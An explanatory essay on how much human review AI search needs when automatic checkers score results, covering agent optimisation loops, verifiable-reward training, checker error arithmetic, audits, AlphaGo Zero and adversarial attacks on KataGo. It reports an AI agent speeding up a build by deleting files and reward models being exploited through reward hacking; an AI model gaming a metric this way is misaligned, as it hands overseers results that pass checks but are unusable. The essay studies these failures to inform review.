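# How much human review AI search needs when its results can be checked automatically

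## What automatic checking and human acceptance each decide

In automated search, an AI system produces many possible solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and the system keeps the ones that score well or learns from them. Developers use it to train language models, speed up software, and look for mathematical constructions and proofs. A search can get through hundreds or thousands of attempts overnight because no person has to look at each one. Whether people can use the results depends largely on how closely the program's scores match what they wanted.

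In early 2026, an engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify wanted to speed up the build of Polaris, a library of interface components. Building software means turning its source code into something that runs, and for Polaris this took 19.1 seconds. The engineer first asked an AI agent for a faster build, but the agent's version did not build. The engineer then put the agent in a loop. In each round, it wrote down an idea, changed the code and timed the build. It kept the change if the build got faster, discarded it if the build got slower or crashed, and continued until someone stopped it. Among other things, the agent found that one step was processing all 580 component files when only 105 needed it, and the build became 65% faster. In some rounds, the agent also gained speed by removing many files. The engineer called these versions "not acceptable" and discarded them by hand.

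A timer could show whether a version was faster, but not whether the people who work on Polaris would want it. For the versions with missing files, the two answers differed.

### Terms

*Search* means producing many proposed solutions, called *candidates*, and keeping or reinforcing those that score well. A candidate might be a move in a game, a proof or a code change. A *checker*, which research papers usually call a verifier, is a program or model that scores candidates without a person. *Acceptance* means that the people who will use a result judge it to be what they wanted.

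Checkers make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a wrong or unacceptable candidate that the checker passes, and a *false rejection* is a correct candidate that the checker fails. Two checkers that Nathan Lambert uses as teaching examples in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* could easily make these errors. One tests a Fibonacci program on three inputs: 0 should give 0, 1 should give 1, and 10 should give 55. A program that returns 55 for every input above 1 passes all three tests but is useless. The other checks a model's answer to a mathematics problem, which the model puts in a box so that a simple text search can find it. If the checker looks only inside the box, a correct answer written anywhere else fails. People will tend to notice false passes because they end up among the results, but someone has to search the discarded candidates to find false rejections.

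Whether people accept a result also depends on what they need it for. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger search from early 2026, in which sixteen agents running Anthropic's Claude model wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The compiler came to 100,000 lines, could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower code than GCC, a standard compiler, does with all of its optimisations off. It also failed to build some projects and relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The result served Carlini well because he wanted to find the limits of the model, but a company that needed a replacement for GCC would have rejected it despite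 the same test scores.

Automatic checks and human reviewers disagree much more often in some fields than in others. In software, for example, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI agents' code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

### How a checker's verdicts train a model

Neither the Shopify search nor Carlini's changed the underlying model. Developers also use checkers during training, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *verifiable reward* is a score that comes from a checker rather than from human ratings.

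*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open language models, gave the method its name. Lambert, who worked on it, writes that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards. They changed the name because a checker can often recognise a right answer without having one stored. For example, many different programs can pass the same tests. The idea of rewarding correct answers was already old, but by Lambert's account OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use it successfully.

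The version that DeepSeek used works as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker scores each one, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The difference is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.
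5. The cycle repeats with other questions, and often returns to the same ones.

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 of them pass. The average score is 2/8, or 0.25. Each passing answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing answer gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the two pushes up and the six pushes down add up to zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread:

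advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43 here, turns the two values into roughly +1.73 and −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this use of group averages under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It takes less computing power than the older method, which Tülu 3 still used, because the older method needs a second model to estimate an answer's expected score. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a later variant that drops the division to reduce a bias.

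If all 8 answers pass or all 8 fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) generates extra answers and filters out every question on which the model was always right or always wrong. This can take a lot of computing. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs about 10 answers on average to get both a pass and a fail, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100. A checker is therefore most useful for training on questions that the model already gets right some of the time.

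The calculation gives a false pass the same value as a true one. If one of the two passing answers in the example is wrong, both still get +0.75. The effect is larger on a hard question. If 7 answers fail and the only pass is false, that answer gets +0.875 before scaling and about +2.65 after.

### Search with a finished model

A finished model can also search without being changed, by producing many candidates for a checker to pick from. Lambert counts this kind of repeated sampling as a method of "inference-time scaling", which means using more computing power when running a model to get better answers. In loops like Shopify's, each version the checker keeps also becomes the starting point for the next attempt, so if a bad change gets through, many later changes can be built on it.

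The difference from training matters a good deal for planning review. The Shopify engineer could find the versions with missing files and delete them. After training, there is no such item to delete, because the effect of a false pass is spread through the model's parameters. Lambert notes that improvements from this kind of training carry over to questions the model has never seen. Presumably, unwanted behavior can carry over too.

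### Human ratings as the earlier bottleneck

Before RLVR, developers relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the main model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some tasks still need this method, such as Lambert's example of a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no answer key and requires a clear, complete and helpful answer. If the request is instead for the sum of all primes below 20, a program only has to compare the answer with 77.

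Part of the trouble with human judgement was how much of it training would have needed. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned its reasoning from rule-based rewards alone, for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 89,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues against the human-written worked solutions that earlier methods used as training examples, because they are hard to supply at scale and tie the model to human ways of reasoning.

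A reward model rates individual answers in place of people, but it only estimates their preferences, and training can exploit its errors. DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen them lead to reward hacking, which means raising the checker's score in ways that do not achieve the intended goal. They did use them for general requests when training the finished R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged the 66,000 comparisons used to train the reward model for helpfulness.

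Tülu 3 supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. In its experiments on school mathematics problems, using the checker's verdict alone worked better than combining it with a reward model's score. But the gains were narrow. The 8-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two main models, improved from 84.3 to 87.6 on those problems, while its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8.

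This method still needs human work, but earlier in the process. Tülu 3 used about 30,000 training questions. Half were mathematics problems for which someone had already supplied the answer. The other half were instructions with constraints, and each type of constraint needed its own checking function.

### Verifier's law

If training works best where a program can do the checking, then the ease of checking should predict which tasks AI systems learn first. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay of July 2025, made that claim in a strong form. Wei, an AI researcher, holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He names five conditions:

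1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

A sudoku takes time to solve but almost none to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Wei adds that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests can make later checks quick. His main example of a system built on easy checking is Google's AlphaEvolve, which he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. It suits problems such as finding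 the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size. This problem meets all five conditions, and the method doesn't have to work on any other problem.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, reached a similar view from practice. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days on training a small language model and found 20 changes that sped up training. Karpathy concluded that a swarm of agents can search this way on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

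Wei's evidence probably doesn't justify the word "law". He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so researchers have mostly measured progress where checking was already easy. His explanation is more persuasive than this track record. He says that quick and reliable checks allow many training updates, each with a lot of information in it. People disagree about whether checking work stays easier than producing it as the work gets harder.

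Of these conditions, speed, scale and continuous reward determine how fast a search can go. Low noise and agreement on what is good determine whether it produces results people want. Shopify's timer did well on the first group but badly on noise, because a build with half its files missing is useless but still gets a good time.

### What a person may have to review

The *goal as stated* can be wrong or incomplete. The Shopify search's only target was build time, so the goal did not include keeping the files. Reviewing a goal takes little reading and can happen before the search starts, but people often notice what they left out only when they see a candidate that lacks it.

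The *checker* can fail to measure the goal even when the goal is right. Carlini writes that it has to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem, and that he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He kept improving the tests during the search. When new features started breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic tests that each change had to pass. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, he wrote a new check that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files.

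People may also have to review *each result*. A checker can greatly reduce how many there are, as it did for Karpathy, who had 20 changes to consider from 700 experiments, but it doesn't always. *Shopify/liquid* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar search by Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, on the company's template software. About 120 experiments produced a proposal with 93 code changes. The software had 974 tests to guard against breakage, and the benchmark showed a 53% gain in speed, but someone still had to decide which changes were worth having. Lütke himself called the result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that some of the gain might hold only on the benchmark.

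When a person rejects a candidate that has passed, it helps to ask which of these was at fault. The Shopify engineer dealt with the missing files by reading through the results. The engineer could instead have added an instruction, which the agent might not have followed, or a test that fails whenever a needed file is missing. Either takes the same effort to write for ten candidates as for ten thousand, while the amount of reading grows with every candidate that passes.

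## Calculating how much review a search needs

How much reading a search creates depends on how many candidates pass its checker. How much of that reading leads to a usable result depends on how many of them are right. Three numbers give a first estimate of both:

- *p* is the share of all candidates that are right.
- *a* is the chance that a right candidate passes the checker.
- *f* is the chance that a wrong candidate passes.

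Of all the candidates, a share *pa* are right and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. *Precision*, the share of passed candidates that are right, is therefore:

precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a search on a hard problem produces 10,000 candidates and one in a thousand is right. The checker passes 90% of right candidates and 1% of wrong ones, so 9 of the 10 right candidates pass, along with about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ones. A reviewer has to read about 109 candidates to find the 9 right ones, a precision of 8.3%. At two hours a review, this takes about 218 hours, or 24 hours for each right result found.

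The table shows what happens when one number changes. The value of *a* is 0.9 throughout.

| p | f | Right passes | Wrong passes | Precision | Review hours per right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 24 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 900 | 90 | 91% | 2.2 |

The last row uses the same checker as the first, but on an easier problem, where one candidate in ten is right. A team could test a checker on easy problems, find that 91% of the candidates that pass are right, and then use the same checker on hard problems, where eleven wrong candidates pass for every right one.

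It is often easier to work with the ratio of right passes to wrong ones:

right passes / wrong passes = p/(1 − p) × a/f

The first factor depends on the search and the problem, and the second on the checker. In the example, *a/f* is 90, so passing the check raises the odds that a result is correct from 1:999 to about 1:11. For most of the results that pass to be correct, *f* has to be below roughly *pa*, and for 90% of them to be correct, it has to be below about a ninth of that.

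Halving *a* lowers precision as much as doubling *f*, but it also discards half of the right results, a loss that precision doesn't measure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from stored attempts by a software agent on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. When an AI checker discarded the patches it rated below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were right and the agent had no second attempt.

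### Error rates of real checkers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the checkers that developers use for training. One of these studies used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2% of the right answers and passed 33.6% of the wrong ones. In another study, a reward model passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The researchers made those wrong answers artificially, so the 2.0% may not hold for mistakes a model makes by itself.

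Models can also write checkers. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write a checker for each of 222 agent tasks, then ran the checkers on 4,993 unseen test cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score when all the models worked in the same agent software. Its checkers accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones. That puts *f* at 5.4% or a little lower, because the other 5.4% of wrong solutions include cases where the checker crashed or gave no verdict.

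Putting these rates into the formula gives the following estimates.

| Checker | a | f | a/f | Precision at p = 0.1 | Precision at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Gupta and Joshi) | 0.608 | 0.020 | 30 | 77% | 3.0% |
| Checkers written by GPT-6 Astra (Yin and colleagues) | 0.674 | 0.054 | 12 | 58% | 1.2% |
| Language model as checker (Gupta and Joshi) | 0.838 | 0.336 | 2.5 | 22% | 0.2% |

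None of the three would be much use on its own for a search that is right once in a thousand attempts. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed most closely, 88–96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case for their task, right or wrong. Such a checker has an *a* of zero, and the others are better than the average suggests. A team can often tell which kind it has by running the checker on one solution known to be right.

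The same arithmetic applies when a checker looks for rare errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) covers AI tools that flag invented references in papers. If 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool are correct. The tools that flag the most references catch at least 87% of the invented ones, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags are correct.

Making a checker stricter lowers *f*, but it can lower *a* just as much. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, tested this with 414 graduate-level science questions that the small model Llama-3.1-8B rarely got right. With two attempts at each question and a perfect checker, the model would have solved 23.3% of them. Bae then used two reward models as checkers, with thresholds set to accept 1% of wrong answers. The system solved 0.3–0.5% of the questions and accepted a wrong answer on 1.6–2.1%. At those thresholds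 the reward models accepted only 2–3% of right answers, so most of the answers they accepted were wrong even though *f* was 1%.

### Why more attempts do not fix a weak checker

If a search finds nothing, letting it run longer makes it more likely that some result will pass the automatic check, but it doesn't make a result that passes more likely to be correct.

In the first example, where *p* is 0.001 and *f* is 0.01, each attempt has about a 1.1% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass is 10% after 10 attempts, 67% after 100 and 99.6% after 500. However many attempts it takes, the first pass has an 8.3% chance of being right. The chance of ending up with a right result is therefore 0.9% after 10 attempts, 5.5% after 100 and 8.2% after 500, and it never exceeds 8.3%. If *f* were zero, the chance of a right result would be 36% after 500 attempts and 99% after 5,000. Iyengar proves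 the general result that, for repeated attempts by one model at one problem, the chance of success is the chance that something passes multiplied by the precision. This also holds if the system collects all the passes and picks one at random.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first stated this limit clearly in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much larger sets of tests. The original tests served as the checker, and the larger sets showed which of the passing programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer. The program passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

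Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. Among the programs that passed the original tests, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones, and the relationship was roughly linear across several model families. For some weak models, a program that passed was less likely to be correct than an unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could make those models as accurate as GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct.

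They also found that later passes were worse than earlier ones, which the formula for a single problem doesn't predict. The reason is that a real search covers problems of different difficulty. The easy ones pass early and drop out, so that later passes come mostly from hard ones. In an appendix, Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model 58% of tasks are easy and the model gets them right 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it gets them right 13% of the time. The checker passes every right program and 25% of wrong ones. A pass is then right 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. For 1,000 tasks, where each task stops at its first pass, these values give:

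| Attempt | New passes | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 669 | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 146 | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 67 | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 25 | 38% |

If a person spends two hours reviewing each pass, finding a right result takes 2.4 hours of review on the first attempt and 5.2 hours on the fourth. If nobody reviews the passes, the number of attempts worth making depends on how much harm a wrong one does. When a wrong pass does four times as much harm as a right one does good, new passes have to be right more than 80% of the time, so only the first attempt is worthwhile. When it does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worthwhile. In the HumanEval experiments with a ratio of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At lower ratios, the results varied more. Passes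 from Code Llama and Cohere's Command models got worse much more slowly than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

Later studies support the main finding. Iyengar reanalysed 17 models on HumanEval and found that *f* is higher for stronger models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The 2024 result appears to show the opposite because it measures the share of passes that are wrong, while Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that pass. GPT-4o writes fewer wrong programs, and those are presumably closer to working. If, for illustration, Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests passed every right program, then 88% of Vicuna's passes and 97% of GPT-4o's would be right, although GPT-4o's *f* is about twenty times as high. So a team that switches to a stronger model has to measure both *p* and *f* again.

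Choosing among attempts can be harder than producing a good one. Iyengar reports that a large set of samples from Llama-3-8B included at least one right answer for 98% of 128 competition mathematics problems, but picking the most common answer got only about 43% right. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a similar gap on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. For 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt by the systems on the public leaderboard had succeeded, so more attempts could add almost nothing and the remaining problem was to find the right one.

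A false pass can also prevent further attempts at a problem. In Bae's simulations, a problem leaves the queue once an answer passes. With 16 attempts per problem and an *f* of 5%, a problem the model can never solve has a 56% chance of leaving with a wrong answer. Making many attempts has a related effect when developers collect passes as training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that although the formula for precision doesn't contain the number of attempts, a large number lets in solutions that pass so rarely that a smaller sample would have missed them.

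Most of this evidence comes from older or smaller models, and Bae leaves open how large the effects are for the strongest reasoning models. I expect them to be smaller on problems these models usually solve, because *p* is higher there, and to return on problems they rarely solve. The calculations also assume that attempts are independent, but an agent that reads the error message from a failed test and revises its program can raise *p* as it goes. It may also learn what the test doesn't cover.

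### Estimating the error rate from an audit

The examples so far have taken *p*, *a* and *f* as known. In practice, a team usually has a set of candidates that passed and wants to know how many are wrong. It can estimate this with an audit, which is a review of a random sample of them.

If a share *e* of the results that pass the automatic check are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen ones is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *e* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. So if a team reviews 300 passing results and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. In general, finding no errors in *n* reviews gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

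| Claim about the passes | Clean reviews needed | Time at two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% wrong | 30 | 60 hours |
| Under 5% wrong | 60 | 120 hours |
| Under 1% wrong | 300 | 600 hours |
| Under 0.1% wrong | 3,000 | 6,000 hours |

If the audit finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two errors it is about 6.3/*n*. One error in 300 reviews therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is under 1.6%. The team should set the number of reviews before it starts, because someone who restarts the count after every error will eventually get 300 reviews in a row without one, even if the error rate is well above 1%.

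This audit measures *e*, which is 1 minus the precision, not *f*. The value of *f* is *e* times the number of passes, divided by the number of wrong candidates. When nearly all candidates are wrong, the total number of candidates can be used as the divisor. If a search passes 5,000 candidates out of a million and a review of 300 random passes finds no errors, *e* is below 1% and *f* is below about 0.005%. The team needs *f* to predict results on harder problems, because *e* changes with *p* even when the checker stays the same.

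A more direct way to estimate *f* is to run the checker on candidates already known to be wrong. If none of 300 pass, *f* is below 1% for candidates of that kind. This takes no review time once the wrong candidates exist, but they need to resemble the mistakes that the search makes. Yin and colleagues, for example, built their wrong cases on purpose, and a search may produce different ones. To get an upper limit on *f* from a result of "no false passes", like the one for the rule-based checker on MATH-500, readers also need to know how many wrong answers were tested.

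If a search keeps only its highest-scoring candidate, the audit should sample those winners rather than all the candidates that passed, because the two groups can differ in accuracy. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that the answer scored highest by a system combining many AI checkers was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers accepted by a randomly chosen AI judge. On the graduate science questions, the top-scoring answer was right less often than an answer accepted by a single judge, about 43% of the time compared with 46–49%.

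### When a clean audit misleads

An audit covers the results of one model, one checker and one mix of problems, so it may no longer apply when any of these changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% when a stronger model produced them, so *f*, the share of wrong answers that passed, rose from 32% to 83%. Small changes to an AI checker's prompt can matter too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that one choice of prompt cut GPT-5.2's performance at checking proofs by 27.3%. Training a model against a checker can also change *f*, even when nobody edits anything, because the model learns from whatever passes.

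**Errors are rare but costly.** A clean audit of 300 is consistent with an error rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 100 wrong results among 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each one costs. If a wrong result takes 500 hours to put right, an error rate of 1% costs an average of five hours per result. That is more than the two hours it takes to review one, so reviewing everything would be cheaper. The two costs are equal when

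error rate = hours per review / hours lost per wrong result

In this example, the division gives 2/500, or 0.4%, and it would take 750 reviews with no errors found to show that the error rate is below that. For errors that no one can undo, such as a leak of private data, the division doesn't give a useful answer, and reviewing a sample is the wrong method.

**Reviewers make mistakes.** If reviewers miss half of the errors, 300 clean reviews support only the claim that the error rate is under 2%. The general limit is 3/*n* divided by the share of errors that reviewers catch. That share may be lower than usual for candidates that have already passed a checker, because the obvious mistakes are gone. Reviewers can also reject good results. If they do this 2% of the time, an audit of 300 perfect results will report about six errors. METR, which compared SWE-bench's tests with maintainers' judgement,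 has measured how much code reviewers disagree. Mixing a few candidates known to be wrong into the sample gives at least a rough estimate of the share of errors a particular reviewer catches.

### Choosing how much to review

1. **Estimate the reading.** Run a small part of the search, count the passes and scale up. Multiply by the time per review. If people can afford to read every pass, they should, since this avoids most of the problems with sampling.

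2. **Read about ten random passes before doing anything else.** If most are wrong, improve the checker or choose easier problems before running the full search. In the first example, cutting *f* from 0.01 to 0.0001 would save 198 hours of review per 10,000 candidates, so even several weeks of work on the checker would pay for itself quickly.

3. **Put a cost on a wrong result.** Divide the hours per review by the hours that one wrong result would cost. If a review takes two hours and a wrong result costs 40, sampling makes sense when the error rate is below 5%, and 60 clean reviews can show that.

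4. **Review every pass if the audit cannot support that rate,** or if one wrong result could do damage that nobody can repair. If the reading would then take too long, run a smaller search.

5. **Review a sample if the audit does support it.** Repeat the audit when the model, the checker, the prompts or the type of problem changes. For a search that runs for months, take a few passes from every batch so that a change nobody noticed has a chance of showing up.

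6. **Review only the checker and the goal if wrong results do very little harm, or if there is a good reason besides the audit to believe that a pass means the result is right.** An audit can never put the error rate at zero. The reason has to come from how the checker works, for example because it tests everything that people want from the result and not just a part of it.

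## Games, where the rules decide the result

In a board game such as chess or Go, a program can apply the rules to any finished game and tell who won, almost instantly and without error. In the earlier formula, *a* is 1 and *f* is 0, so precision is 100% however rarely a search produces a win. Winning is also the designers' goal for a Go program, so nobody has to read the games to check whether the wins are acceptable.

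### How AlphaGo Zero learned from game results

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the Go program AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo started by imitating human games, but AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop of four steps in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

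1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play to a position that the search has not yet examined, asks the network for its value there, and updates the average value of every move on the way. The program then favours the moves that the simulations tried most often.
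3. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules. Every position in the game gets a +1 if the player to move went on to win and a −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its values closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games.

In the second step, each simulation picks the move with the highest total of

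average value + c × probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where *c* is a constant and a visit is one simulation passing through. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. One move has an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.6 and 50 visits, which gives 0.22. Another has an average of 0.15, a probability of 0.1 and only 5 visits, which gives 0.32, so the search tries the second move next. This is how it can find good moves that the network rates as unlikely.

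In the last step, training reduces this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here *z* is the result, *v* is the value the network predicted, *π* is the share of the search that went to each move, and *p* is the network's probability for that move. The full formula adds a small penalty on large parameters. If the network predicted 0.6, the first term is 0.16 when the player won and 2.56 when the player lost.

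The result measures the whole game exactly but each move only roughly. A player who makes a hundred good moves and then one fatal blunder gets −1 for all of them. These errors mostly average out over millions of games, and the search gives the network a separate target for its moves.

The researchers also saved time by having the program resign games it was likely to lose, so those results depended on the network's estimates instead of the rules. To check the resignations, they had the program play 10% of games to the end, and used these games to keep the share of wrong resignations below 5%. This is the same kind of audit as in the previous section, but it needed no reviewers because the rules determined the correct result.

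Each new version of the network also played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong version would do this by luck about 2% of the time.

### Training size and results

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its program, AlphaZero, dropped the 400-game test and kept updating one network. It also counted draws as 0. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that one program could be both general and strong.

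| Program | Games against itself | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
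| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60 wins, 40 losses |

These were strong opponents. AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. A reviewer who judged moves by whether an expert would play them might well have chosen the weaker program. DeepMind later applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to mathematics with AlphaProof, which treats proving as a game.

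### What people still supplied

People gave AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the rules, including the legal moves and the ways a game can end. They also chose a network whose layout matches the grid of the board. For AlphaGo Zero, they added the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position. For AlphaZero, they counted chess and shogi games that went on too long as draws.

Even in Go, people had to choose which scoring rules the program would use. Under the Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules, the score is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories. Human players can resolve this by agreement, but a program playing millions of games cannot, so the researchers used the Tromp-Taylor rules in training, which a program can apply to any final position. They kept the Chinese rules for tournament games.

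AlphaZero's largest input was computing power. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. If all 5,000 ran for the full nine hours of chess training, each game took about 3.7 seconds of one chip's time, almost all of it spent choosing moves. An exact checker needs very little computation to judge results, but a search still needs computing power to generate the candidates.

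### Positions that self-play does not reach

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from games between copies of themselves. If neither copy plays towards a certain kind of position, the program gets no game results from it and may play it badly.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such positions in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could place stones or pass like any other player, and it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

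The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by leaving a few stray stones inside KataGo's territory and getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and give KataGo the territory, but under Tromp-Taylor rules KataGo did not get those points. The adversary trained with 0.13% of the computing power KataGo had used, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

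They trained another adversary against this corrected version, and it found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helps, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
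|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already stronger than the best human players at 4,096 positions per move, and at 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then used the strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

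The rules decided every one of these games correctly. The mistake was to infer from KataGo's many wins that it would not make simple blunders, which no checker had tested. Reading more of its ordinary games would probably not have helped. If such a ring decided one ordinary game in 100,000, a random sample of 300 games would have a 0.3% chance of including one. But an opponent who knows the trick can make such a ring decide almost every game. Players had used KataGo widely since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

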